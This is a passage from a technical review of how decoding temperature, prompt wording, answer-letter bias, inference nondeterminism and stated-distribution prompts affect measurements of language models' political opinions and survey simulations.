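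Sampling a single answer at a higher temperature is no better, because a model with a 60–40 lean gives the minority answer 40% of the time. This practice seems to have been common. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 papers that gave models the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire. Eight did not report their decoding settings, and six of those very likely used a default temperature above zero and ran each prompt only once.

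### Where the uncertainty goes

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It turns the answers into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each between −10 and 10. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the test to measure how much of the variation in a model's score comes from the model's own answer distribution and how much from the prompt. The scoring rule is secret, so they submitted 372 sets of random answers to the test's website and worked out the weights from the scores.

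Debevc and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, four from the Gemma 3 family (1 to 27 billion parameters) and four from Qwen 3 (4 to 32 billion). Trying every combination of prompt features would have taken millions of evaluations per model, so they drew 300 configurations that covered each feature evenly. The configurations differed in language (14 in all), introductory text, instruction wording, layout, option labels and option order. Some runs also assigned the model a political persona, with varied wording. For each prompt, they read the probabilities of the four answer labels, which let them calculate the average score and its variance without sampling any answers.

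They then split the total variance in two:

Var(C) = E_s[Var(C | s)] + Var_s(E[C | s])

C is the score on one axis and s is a prompt configuration. The first term is the variance of the score for a fixed prompt, averaged over all prompts. Debevc and colleagues call it response entropy, although it is a variance. The second term, prompt sensitivity, is how much the average score varies from one prompt to another.

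For the four largest models, they traced these components at temperatures from 0 to 2. Their total stayed roughly flat. As the temperature fell, response entropy shrank, but scores became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. A researcher who repeats one prompt at temperature zero sees the same score every time and may conclude that the model's position is stable, because the remaining uncertainty only shows up when someone rewords the question.

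A single question is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a model agrees with a statement 52% of the time under one wording and 48% of the time under another, and a researcher uses both wordings equally often. Counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0 gives these variances:

| Temperature | Agreement, first wording | Agreement, second wording | Response entropy | Prompt sensitivity | Total |
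|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 0.2496 | 0.0004 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 83% | 17% | 0.140 | 0.110 | 0.25 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At T = 1 nearly all of the variance is response entropy, and under greedy decoding all of it is prompt sensitivity.

The total is constant here because the two wordings lean in opposite directions by the same amount, which keeps overall agreement at 50%. If both wordings instead gave 60% agreement, the total would fall from 0.24 at T = 1 to zero under greedy decoding, and every answer would be the same. A roughly flat total therefore suggests that changing the prompt often changed the most likely answer in the models Debevc and colleagues tested.

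The choice of temperature matters much more when measuring the Qwen models than when measuring the Gemma models. The Gemma curves were fairly flat even down to temperature zero, as one would expect if the models already put nearly all their probability on one answer for each prompt. If a model agrees 99% of the time under one wording and 1% under the other, prompt sensitivity already accounts for 96% of its variance at T = 1, so greedy decoding can raise that share by only four percentage points. Debevc and colleagues suspect that post-training made the Gemma models overconfident. The Qwen curves were much steeper, and a lot of the variance shifted from response entropy to prompt sensitivity as the temperature fell. At T = 1, Qwen's scores were more sensitive to the prompt on the economic axis than on the social axis, but greedy decoding reversed that order.

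Debevc and colleagues recommend T = 1, partly because they think it maximises the signal, meaning the distance between the average scores of different personas. But in their own curves, the signal is strongest at zero and falls steadily as the temperature rises. Their other reason, that T = 1 doesn't artificially inflate prompt sensitivity, is better.

Röttger and colleagues had already found that greedy answers can change with small changes in wording. They ran all their experiments at temperature zero, and in one they asked two models about all 62 statements using ten minimally different prompts, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on". Mistral 7B, a small open model, contradicted itself on 14 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". For each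 model, the two most distant results were further apart than the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, though all results stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart. Röttger and colleagues did not record probabilities, so some of the reversals may have come from near-ties and others from large shifts in the model's answer distribution.

### Mixed opinion or noise?

A model may produce a 52–48 split regardless of the question's content, so the split may not reflect a mixed opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) provide the best evidence for this concern in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey and recorded the probabilities of the answer letters. The US Census Bureau uses this survey to collect facts such as people's sex, income and health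 insurance.

All the models had a substantial bias related to the letter A, and the smaller ones mostly favoured it. One question asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months. In the paper's illustration, a model gives A a probability of about 80% whether A stands for "yes" or "no". Averaging over the two orders produces a nearly even split, even though most people answer "no". When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over option orders, base models (those without post-training) of every size gave close to uniformly random answers on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question but were still closer to random than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but it was nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

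If a model's answers are spread almost evenly across the options, it will appear to agree most with whichever group is most evenly divided, which undermines some claims about whose opinions a model represents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too. An earlier study had reported that base models best matched moderates and people on lower incomes, and those groups' answers were the closest to random within their categories.

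The census questions are a harsh test, because a model has no sex or health insurance to report, but the objection applies to any even split. Greedy decoding makes the problem worse. A model that is biased towards the letter A will answer "yes" every time if "yes" comes first, and the researcher will record a firm stance. On the Political Compass Test, a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", regardless of the statement would get a social score of +4.36, which is well into the authoritarian range.

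Splitting the variance helps to detect this kind of bias. If a model assigns A a probability of 85% in both orders, about half of the variance comes from response entropy and half from prompt sensitivity. If it assigns "yes" a probability of 50% in both orders, all of the variance comes from response entropy. But a steady 50–50 split could still be noise, so a researcher also needs to check whether the answers depend on what the statements say.

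Debevc and colleagues devised a test for that. They used four versions of the answer list, reversing the order of the answers, the order of the labels, both or neither, so that a preference for a letter or position would cancel out. They then recorded the political direction of the model's most likely answer to each statement. If a model ignores the statements, its answers should lean in any given direction exactly half the time. The table gives the results without a persona. Its reference direction is libertarian-left because earlier studies had found that lean.

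| Model | "Strongly" answers, economic items | Left-pointing answers, economic items | Libertarian-pointing answers, social items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 79% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 67% | 69% |

Gemma 3 1B appears centrist on the chart because its likeliest answers, most of them strongly worded, point in both directions equally often. A model with real but mixed views could also score 50%, but it should change its answers when told to play a Marxist or a libertarian. Gemma 3 1B stayed at 50% under every persona, while the larger models changed their answers. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 by default, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics.

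This is good evidence that the larger models' answers depend on the content of the statements. But because the test pools many statements, it can't show whether a 52–48 split on one of them is a mixed opinion. To check a single statement, a researcher could also ask about its opposite. A model that agrees 60% of the time with lowering the voting age should disagree about 60% of the time with keeping it where it is. If it agrees 60% of the time with both, it is biased toward agreeing. This check can change the result, since Röttger and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 looked substantially more centrist on a negated version of the Political Compass Test.

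### Letters, forced choices and written answers

Reading the probabilities of the answer letters avoids sampling noise, but the letter may not match what the model then writes. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the letter with the written answer for six instruction-tuned models on 414 questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options shuffled. They recorded the most likely first letter, had the model write a full response under greedy decoding, and used a classifier with 99% accuracy to identify which option the response matched.

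For Llama 2 7B, the most likely first letter differed from the written answer in up to 66% of cases. The mismatch was much smaller for larger Llama 2 models, falling to 13% for the 70B model. Some responses began with a word like "Sure", so the first-token probabilities were a poor guide to the eventual choice. Refusals were another major cause, and Llama 2 7B refused about half the questions. The prompt could also skew the first-letter probabilities. When the prompt included a format example ending in "Answer: C", C was the 70B model's most likely first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt simply told it to start with a letter. Its written answers after the format example were spread more evenly.

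In five of the six models, written answers also changed less when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers were also more robust to a wider range of prompt changes, except in a model whose first-letter answers already matched its written ones. These models are old, and the mismatch was smaller in larger models, so it may be smaller today, but researchers can't assume it has gone away.

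The main results of Debevc and colleagues also rely on first-token probabilities, so the same doubt applies to them. In a smaller English-only test, the models wrote an answer before choosing an option. When the written answer contained a clear stance, the option matched it 95% of the time. The final choice therefore usually follows the text, but a model asked for a letter straight away might choose a different option. In the few prompts that matched exactly, 12 per model, writing an ordinary answer first moved the economic score by −0.65 and the social score by −0.72 on average, but these estimates were too uncertain to rule out no change. The shifts were larger when Qwen models reasoned first, at −1.91 and −1.54.

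A questionnaire also forces a choice that a model might not otherwise make. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the four options without insisting that they pick one. Even the most compliant model failed to give a valid answer about a quarter of the time. Three of the four GPT models never gave one, and neither did Zephyr, an open model based on Mistral 7B. In a sample of 100 invalid responses, the model argued for both sides in 63 and refused to answer in only 6. Forced-choice prompts can't detect Overton pluralism, where one response sets out the range of reasonable views, because such a response counts as a failure.

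Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for free text, such as a blog post, still telling them to take a clear side. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. Neither model made the opposite switch on any statement. If greedy decoding had only been breaking near-ties at random, reversals should have occurred in both directions, so the format must have changed the models' leans. Sampling at T = 1 would have shown the size of those changes but not removed them.

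Some researchers still prefer forced choice. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the format misses the richness of open-ended stances, but describes it as a consistent and practical way to compare many models. The format is reasonable for comparing models under identical conditions, but its results are a poor guide to what a user will read after asking for help with an essay.

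### When temperature zero gives different answers

On most servers, greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt, although in theory it should always give the same one. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

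The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The scores for one person's prompt therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one comes first.

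The problem can be fixed, but the fix slows the model down. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for people who run their own models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. The variation is still a problem, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026).

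Rounding is likely to change a one-letter answer only when the model is almost exactly undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding affects probabilities near 0 or 1 least, and that shorter answers are safer because they contain fewer tokens that could change. The risk is much greater when the model reasons at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the batch size or the number or version of the GPUs could significantly change greedy responses, especially in reasoning models.

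Repeating a question at temperature zero and counting the answers therefore does not recover the lean. The 992–8 split reflects how often rounding on the server put each token ahead, so it does not show that the model gave "New York City" a probability of 0.8%. The two continuations may have been almost equally likely. Similarly, a model split almost 50–50 on votes at 16 could answer "yes" 99 times in 100 at temperature zero on one server and 50 times in 100 on another.

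### A protocol for measuring a lean

These problems suggest a better procedure. The researcher should use neutral sampling, or record the provider's fixed setting where the provider no longer allows a choice. If a model says "yes" in 60 of 100 answers, the standard error is about 5 percentage points:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

The 95% interval then runs from about 50% to 70%, so 100 answers are barely enough to tell a 60–40 lean from an even split. With 400 answers, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points.

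That calculation covers only the prompt that the researcher used. Suppose different wordings of the question give different probabilities of "yes", with an average of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The same 100 answers then estimate the average much better if they are spread over many wordings:

| Wordings | Answers per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11 points |
| 10 | 10 | 6 points |
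| 50 | 2 | 5 points |

A study needs at least two answers per wording to separate response entropy from prompt sensitivity, and both quantities are worth reporting. The wordings should include every option order, or a balanced selection of orders, and some open-ended prompts if the conclusion is meant to apply to ordinary conversations.

Greedy decoding still distorts the result when a researcher averages answers over hundreds of wordings. If the probabilities in this example follow a bell curve, "yes" is the most likely answer for about 84% of wordings. The researcher would therefore report about 84% support, although the average probability of "yes" is 60%.

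When the provider supplies log-probabilities, researchers can get more information from each answer. Sun and Zhang let the model write its response normally, find the first token that settles the choice, and record the probability of each option at that point. In "I would choose Pampers", the deciding token is the start of the brand name. The method also handles responses that begin with "Sure", because the deciding token can appear anywhere in the response. Sun and Zhang prove that under neutral sampling the average of these probabilities approaches the same value as the share of sampled choices, usually with less noise.

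A test of the method on GPT-4o used 16 prices for Pampers and 1,000 responses at each price. Counting choices would have needed about 24 times as many responses to estimate the brand's share as precisely, and about 20 times as many to estimate sensitivity to price. The method still depends on the temperature. Below T = 1, the sampled choices over-represented the leading brand. The recorded probabilities also lose their guarantee, because temperature affects the words that come before the deciding token.

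Recording probabilities saves few runs when a model's reasoning has already settled the answer before the deciding token. In the example where 60% of reasoning texts support votes at 16, it would save only about 4% of the runs, so researchers might as well count stances. Asking the model to state percentages takes less computation, but those percentages may not match how it answers.

Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to the setting they tested. For example, a researcher could report that "across 50 English wordings at T = 1, the model chose 'yes' to votes at 16 in 60% of forced-choice answers, with a standard error of 5 points". Writing that "the model supports votes at 16" would go beyond the setting tested, even if every answer at temperature zero was "yes".

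## Comparison studies: asking the model to state a distribution

A researcher gets a verbalized, or stated, distribution by asking the model how people's answers divide instead of asking for its stance. For the voting example, the prompt might read, "What percentage of British adults think 16-year-olds should have the vote, and what percentage think they should not? Reply with two numbers that add up to 100." The reply might be "Should: 60, should not: 40".

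A split between stances can survive greedy decoding when the model is asked to state a distribution, because decoding then selects a number rather than a stance. Suppose that, as the percentage for one stance, the model would write 55 with a probability of 20%, 60 with 45%, 65 with 25% and 70 with 10%. Greedy decoding writes 60 every time, which is close to the average of about 61 that sampling from these probabilities would give.

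*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* gave Llama-3.3-70B a list of 300 airports and asked it to state the probability that a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly to each. Across repeated replies, the stated distributions covered 32 destinations at a temperature of 0.2 and 27 under greedy decoding.

This protection depends on the model's candidate numbers being close together. If a model would write 30 with 55% probability and 70 with 45% probability, greedy decoding always reports 30, although the average is 48.

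### Coins, letters and percentages

Meister and colleagues began with a test that has a known answer. Their prompt gave the probability of heads for a biased coin and told the model to simulate one flip. A model that followed the instruction would give the token "H" that probability, but the log-probabilities were far off. The results were much closer when the model wrote 30 flips in one reply or stated the probability as a number. The 30 flips were probably closer because the model can take earlier flips into account within one reply, but not across separate replies.

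The coin test is weak evidence about stated numbers because the model only has to copy the right number from the prompt. In the main benchmark, which is harder, models have to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women answered questions from OpinionQA (US opinion polls by the Pew Research Center), GlobalOpinionQA, and a new survey about which books people would like to read. The table gives the average total variation distance between the model and human answer distributions, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two match.

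| Model | Log-probabilities | Log-probabilities, rescaled by a temperature | 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic Haiku | | | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Anthropic Opus | | | 0.325 | 0.226 |

The raw log-probabilities did worse than treating every option as equally likely, which would have scored 0.363. The models themselves had put too much probability on one or two options. Rescaling with a temperature halved GPT-4's error, so its probabilities held useful information about people's answers but were too sharp. Llama 3 70B improved very little, so excess sharpness was not its main problem.

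Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They divide the error of the 30 answers by the error of the stated percentages and subtract 1. The gap runs from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Opus. Some of it is sampling noise, since 30 random draws from the true human distribution would have an error of 0.115. But noise can't explain all of it, because GPT-4 and Opus stated percentages about equally well, and Opus's gap is twice as large as GPT-4's.

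Most survey simulations rely on separate replies, as do people who ask a chatbot a question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared separate replies with stated distributions, using GPT-4o at a temperature of 1. On 100 OpinionQA questions, they collected one answer from each of 100 personas (short descriptions of imaginary respondents). The distance between the pooled answers and the survey results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 for a single request for the whole distribution, with no personas. The single request was still closer when the personas were drawn from the people who had actually answered each question.

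Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same persona 50 times, asking for a single answer each time. For 57% of the persona–question pairs, the model gave the same answer every time. In a simpler test, they told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. The gap between the top two scores in tests of this kind ranged from 3.75 to over 16. With a gap of 14, restoring a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the API's maximum was 2. Asking for percentages can therefore reveal a spread of answers that repeated sampling would not show at any available temperature.

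The objection about copying also applies to the A-and-B test, because the prompt again contained the numbers. Jang and colleagues accept that describing a distribution is the easier task, but they reply that this asymmetry is the finding, since survey simulations depend on the harder task. The objection does not apply to the OpinionQA result, because that prompt did not include the survey's results.

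### Simulated people

A model can state a distribution for one simulated person or for a population. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) gave ten open-weight models descriptions of real survey respondents and used eight methods to get the models' predictions, producing 32 million responses. One method made the model pick a single option, and another made it state a probability for every option. To compare subpopulations, such as women or the residents of one state, they averaged the predictions for everyone in each group.

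The way a model is asked for a prediction affects the average across respondents. Suppose 100 respondents have the same description, and 60% of people who fit it vote for one party. A model that picks the most likely option for each respondent predicts 100% for that party, while a model that states 60% each time gets the average right. A description also doesn't always determine a person's vote. For example, one respondent in the US data was a strong Democrat from California who voted for Donald Trump.

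The table shows how the error changed when models stated a distribution instead of picking one option. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Survey | What it asked | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| American National Election Study, 2016 | Presidential vote | −0.048 |
| German Longitudinal Election Study, 2017 | Federal election vote | −0.108 |
| German Longitudinal Election Study, 2025 | Federal election vote | −0.012 |
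| American Trends Panel, 2021 | Views on social and cultural change | +0.005 |

The last row uses a different distance measure, suited to five-point scales, so its size isn't comparable with the others. Its direction still matters because this is the only one of the four surveys about opinions rather than votes. It covers only seven questions and 500 people, and the loss is tiny, but the result doesn't support using the method person by person on opinions. Jang and colleagues got their good result by asking about the whole population at once.

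Stated percentages might be more accurate when a model has seen the published figures, which could also explain the small gain for 2025. Ahnert and colleagues note that the 2016 and 2017 results may have been in the models' training data, while the 2025 results very probably were not. This explanation is only a guess, because picking one option worked better in 2025 too, which left less room to improve.

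*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* tested how much of the advantage remains once real survey data is available. It scored agreement with human answers on a scale where 100 is perfect. Across three surveys and five models, stated distributions averaged 80 and repeated single answers averaged 64. The comparison put the single answers at a disadvantage, because each distribution built from them used only five answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. The small sample adds noise, and the temperature sharpens the distribution.

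The researchers then trained a simple regression on human survey results to correct the models' distributions. After the correction, both methods scored about 85. On OpinionQA, the corrected single answers scored higher, 89 to 87. So much of the error in the single answers was regular enough for a fixed correction to remove, and training the correction took only a handful of known distributions. The correction helped on average but made the results worse for some demographic groups.

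*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and simulated distributions from newer models on nine tasks drawn from economic games and a personality questionnaire. It simulated a distribution by asking a model about many individuals and pooling the answers, and got a stated one by asking a single question about the whole population. As with older models, most general-purpose models were more accurate when stating the distribution.

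The questionnaire tasks differ in how much information the model gets about each person it simulates. The table gives the average distance from the human answers on a five-point scale. Centaur-70B was trained on records of people's choices in psychology experiments.

| What the simulation knows about each person | Claude Opus 5, simulated | Claude Opus 5, stated | Centaur-70B, simulated | Centaur-70B, stated |
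|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Earlier answers | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| All 49 other answers | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Resampling the human answers gives a distance of about 0.26, so Opus 5's stated distributions are close to the best possible score. Its simulated people score far worse than its stated distributions when it has only demographics, but better once it has the other 49 answers. All 13 general-purpose models tested both ways did better stating the distribution when given only demographics, and 12 of the 13 did better simulating people when given 49 answers. Individual details give the simulated people reasons to differ that a demographic description does not.

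Centaur-70B reverses the usual result. It simulates a varied population well but was the worst of the tested models at stating distributions. Its simulations reproduced 93% of the human standard deviation across the nine tasks, compared with 53% for Opus 5. Training on human behaviour can therefore restore most of the spread, so poor sampling is not a fixed property of language models. The questionnaire asks about personality rather than politics, so these numbers may not carry over to contested questions.

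### Preference training as a lower temperature

Decoding can't explain the excess sharpness in these models' own probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation that has the same mathematical form as a low temperature. It starts from the premise that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text. If the annotators who compare a model's answers during post-training share this tendency, they will reward typical answers for being typical.

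*Verbalized Sampling* writes the reward for answer y to prompt x as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref is the reference model, meaning the model before preference training. Its probability for an answer serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. The number α is the strength of the annotators' bias, and ε is a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Preference training then looks for a model with a high average reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model. A known result gives the best solution to that problem:

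π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Substituting the reward turns the bias term into an extra power of π_ref, and ε cancels:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If annotators favour typical text even slightly, α is positive and γ is above 1. When two answers are equally good, the last factor also cancels, leaving only the power γ, which gives the odds formula with T = 1/γ. If α is four times β, for example, the power is 5, which sharpens a lean as much as a temperature of 0.2 does. Users would then see this sharper split even under neutral sampling.

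For longer answers, the power applies to complete texts, not to each token. A stance with many possible wordings can therefore lose out to one with few, as agreement does in the "No", "Yes", "Certainly" example. If annotators rate "no" as the better answer, the reward term in preference training can also make "no" the most likely answer, which a temperature can't do. With a power of 2 and a reward advantage of 2β for "no", the probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 23%.

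To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct from the public dataset HelpSteer. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability still tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't give the size of γ for any deployed model. γ also depends on β, and the test used the probability per token, while the formula needs the probability of the complete text. Equal correctness also has no clear counterpart on a question about whether 16-year-olds should vote.

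Other results suggest that biased preferences are at most part of the cause. Jang and colleagues measured how far models strayed from distributions they had been told to sample from. The average error for Mistral 7B rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 in the instruction-tuned version, although its developer describes a process without reinforcement learning from human preferences. They also followed OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer has released every training stage:

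| Stage of OLMo 2 | Average error |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences | 0.411 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.442 |

Preference training accounts for about 44% of the total rise, and training on example answers for nearly as much. The typicality argument applies only to the preference stage. More training doesn't always have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code but not instruction-tuned sampled slightly better than its base model.

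### What Verbalized Sampling improves

Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt. Instead of writing only "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user first writes "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" and then makes the request. In their illustration, the direct prompt returns the same joke five times, while the new prompt returns five different jokes. They explain that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, whereas the most typical reply to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a varied list. A sharpened model therefore still produces variety, because the single reply it favours contains several different jokes.

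The largest reported gains are in creative writing. For poems, stories and jokes, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did and raised human ratings by about 26%. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and more capable models tended to benefit more. The paper also reports more human-like behaviour in simulated conversations about donating to charity, more varied synthetic training data, and a more balanced spread of answers to requests such as "Name a US state".

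None of those tests is an opinion survey. The best evidence on opinions comes from Jang and colleagues, who also ran Verbalized Sampling on their 100 OpinionQA questions. They found no statistically significant difference between it and simply asking for percentages, so its benefit seems to carry over to opinions, but it has no clear advantage over the simpler method.

Even when the goal is variety in general, asking for probabilities may not help beyond asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for answers with probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers in a plain list, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain list reached 93% coverage and a list with probabilities reached 87%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

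For opinions, a plain list doesn't show how common each view is. A list of "yes", "no" and "only in local elections" looks the same whether 2% or 40% of people hold the last view. Probabilities supply that information, but someone has to add them up by stance. If three of five sampled answers support votes at 16 in different words, the probability of support is the sum of those three answers' probabilities.

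### Whose views the percentages describe

A reply of "60% yes, 40% no" could be an estimate of public opinion, of how often texts take each side, or of how often the model itself would give each answer. Even if the prompt asks for one of these, the numbers may not describe it.

The distribution a model states can be far from the choices it makes. When *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name a single destination from Indianapolis, the model chose Chicago O'Hare every time at a temperature of 0.2 and 97% of the time at 1.0. Yet a single stated distribution listed about 35 destinations, and the model's stated distributions gave the top one only about 17% on average. A model could likewise state that the public is split 60–40 on lowering the voting age to 16, yet answer "yes" every time a user asks for its own view.

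Asking for a distribution does not restore the minority answers that sharpening removed. It replaces them with a report of other people's views, which is what a survey simulation needs. Such a report may also suit a chatbot user who wants to know where opinion stands. Greedy decoding is reasonable for questions with one correct answer, such as what share of British adults support votes at 16, which a poll can check. But whether 16-year-olds should have the vote is a different question, and percentages contain none of the arguments that Overton pluralism requires.

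If the percentages are meant as facts about people, they can be wrong, and repeating the request won't reveal the error. In the airport study, the leading destinations stabilized after a few replies from the same model, but different models disagreed. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models named the same top destination for only about 30% of the 20 traveller profiles. At least one of them must often have been wrong about real travellers, although the study had no human data to show which. An application that switched models could therefore tell its users something different about what people prefer, even with the same prompt.

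Where human data exist for comparison, the model's stated percentages are fairly accurate, but not accurate enough to replace a poll. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess how groups had answered surveys. Their guesses had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages on the same surveys. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on people's guesses about one another's opinions, so doing slightly better than those guesses is a low bar.

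Errors about particular groups are more worrying than the average error. When Meister and colleagues told models to answer the survey about books as Democrats, the models said they were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats. Such replies include a range of answers but still misdescribe the group. Adding the true results for five similar questions to the prompt greatly reduced the error, so the best remedy is some real survey data from the group in question. That data isn't available for every group, and models probably also know least about the groups that polls rarely reach.

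The prompt needs to name the population. The question "What percentage of people support votes at 16?" leaves the model to pick a country and a year, which the reply may not mention. If a developer specifies both in the prompt, the claim can at least be checked.

Even an accurate distribution loses its spread if the application displays only the top option. Splits of 55–45 and 95–5 both become "most people agree". To score predictions for individual people, Ahnert and colleagues had to keep only the most probable option from each stated distribution. For a product, the obvious solution is to show all the percentages. If it has to give a single answer, the software can draw a stance at random in the stated proportions and have the model write from that stance, so the random choice happens outside the model.

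## Experiments with other ways of sampling

Neutral sampling draws from the model's own answer distribution, so it can undo the sharpening caused by decoding settings but can't widen a distribution that training has made narrow. If the model is split 98–2, neutral sampling gives 98–2, no matter how divided people are. Getting more spread requires distorting the model's probabilities, changing the prompt, adding outside randomness, or retraining the model.

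### Temperatures above 1

The simplest distortion is a temperature above 1. Suppose a model has a 95% probability of answering "yes" to letting 16-year-olds vote, or odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, about 4.4 to 1, so the split becomes 81–19. Higher temperatures bring it closer to 50–50. The formula doesn't use public opinion, so any improvement from the extra spread is luck. The table gives the distance, in percentage points, between the model's split and three possible populations.

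| Population (yes–no) | T = 1 (95–5) | T = 2 (81–19) | T = 5 (64–36) | Limit (50–50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 0 | 14 | 31 | 45 |
| 80–20 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 30 |
| 30–70 | 65 | 51 | 34 | 20 |

A temperature of 2 almost exactly matches the 80–20 population, but a developer would have to know the 80% figure already to choose that setting. For the 95–5 population, every increase in temperature makes the match worse. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a concentrated distribution can be entirely appropriate when people strongly agree. For the 30–70 population, a higher temperature always improves the match but never brings it closer than 20 points, because no temperature can make "no" the likelier answer.

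Different questions also need different temperatures. Changing a 95–5 split to 80–20 takes a temperature of about 2.1. The same temperature turns a 60–40 split into 55–45, which is less accurate if the public is split 60–40 on that question.

High temperatures also make nonsense more likely, which is why invalid answers increased in the survey tests. Cut-off rules such as min-p are meant to remove the nonsense while the temperature adds variety. As with top-p, whether a minority stance survives can depend on the order of the two steps. With min-p at 0.1 and a 95–5 split, the threshold is 9.5%, so a decoder that applies min-p first drops "no" and the split becomes 100–0. If the decoder first applies a temperature of 2, "no" rises to 19%, above the new threshold of about 8%, and the split becomes 81–19.

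### Why cut-off rules recover so little variety

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models to find out why existing sampling rules fail to recover meaningful diversity. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 usually answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

They score a decoding rule on validity and diversity. Validity is the probability that an answer is acceptable. Diversity is the effective number of different valid answers (the exponential of their entropy) divided by the total number of valid answers. A model that names only five US states, all equally often, has a diversity of 5/50, or 0.1.

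They attribute low diversity to poor calibration, which here concerns how a model distributes probability over the next token, not the match between confidence and accuracy:

- Under order calibration, every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one.
- Under shape calibration, each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that continue from it. For a random digit, each of the ten digits should get 10%.

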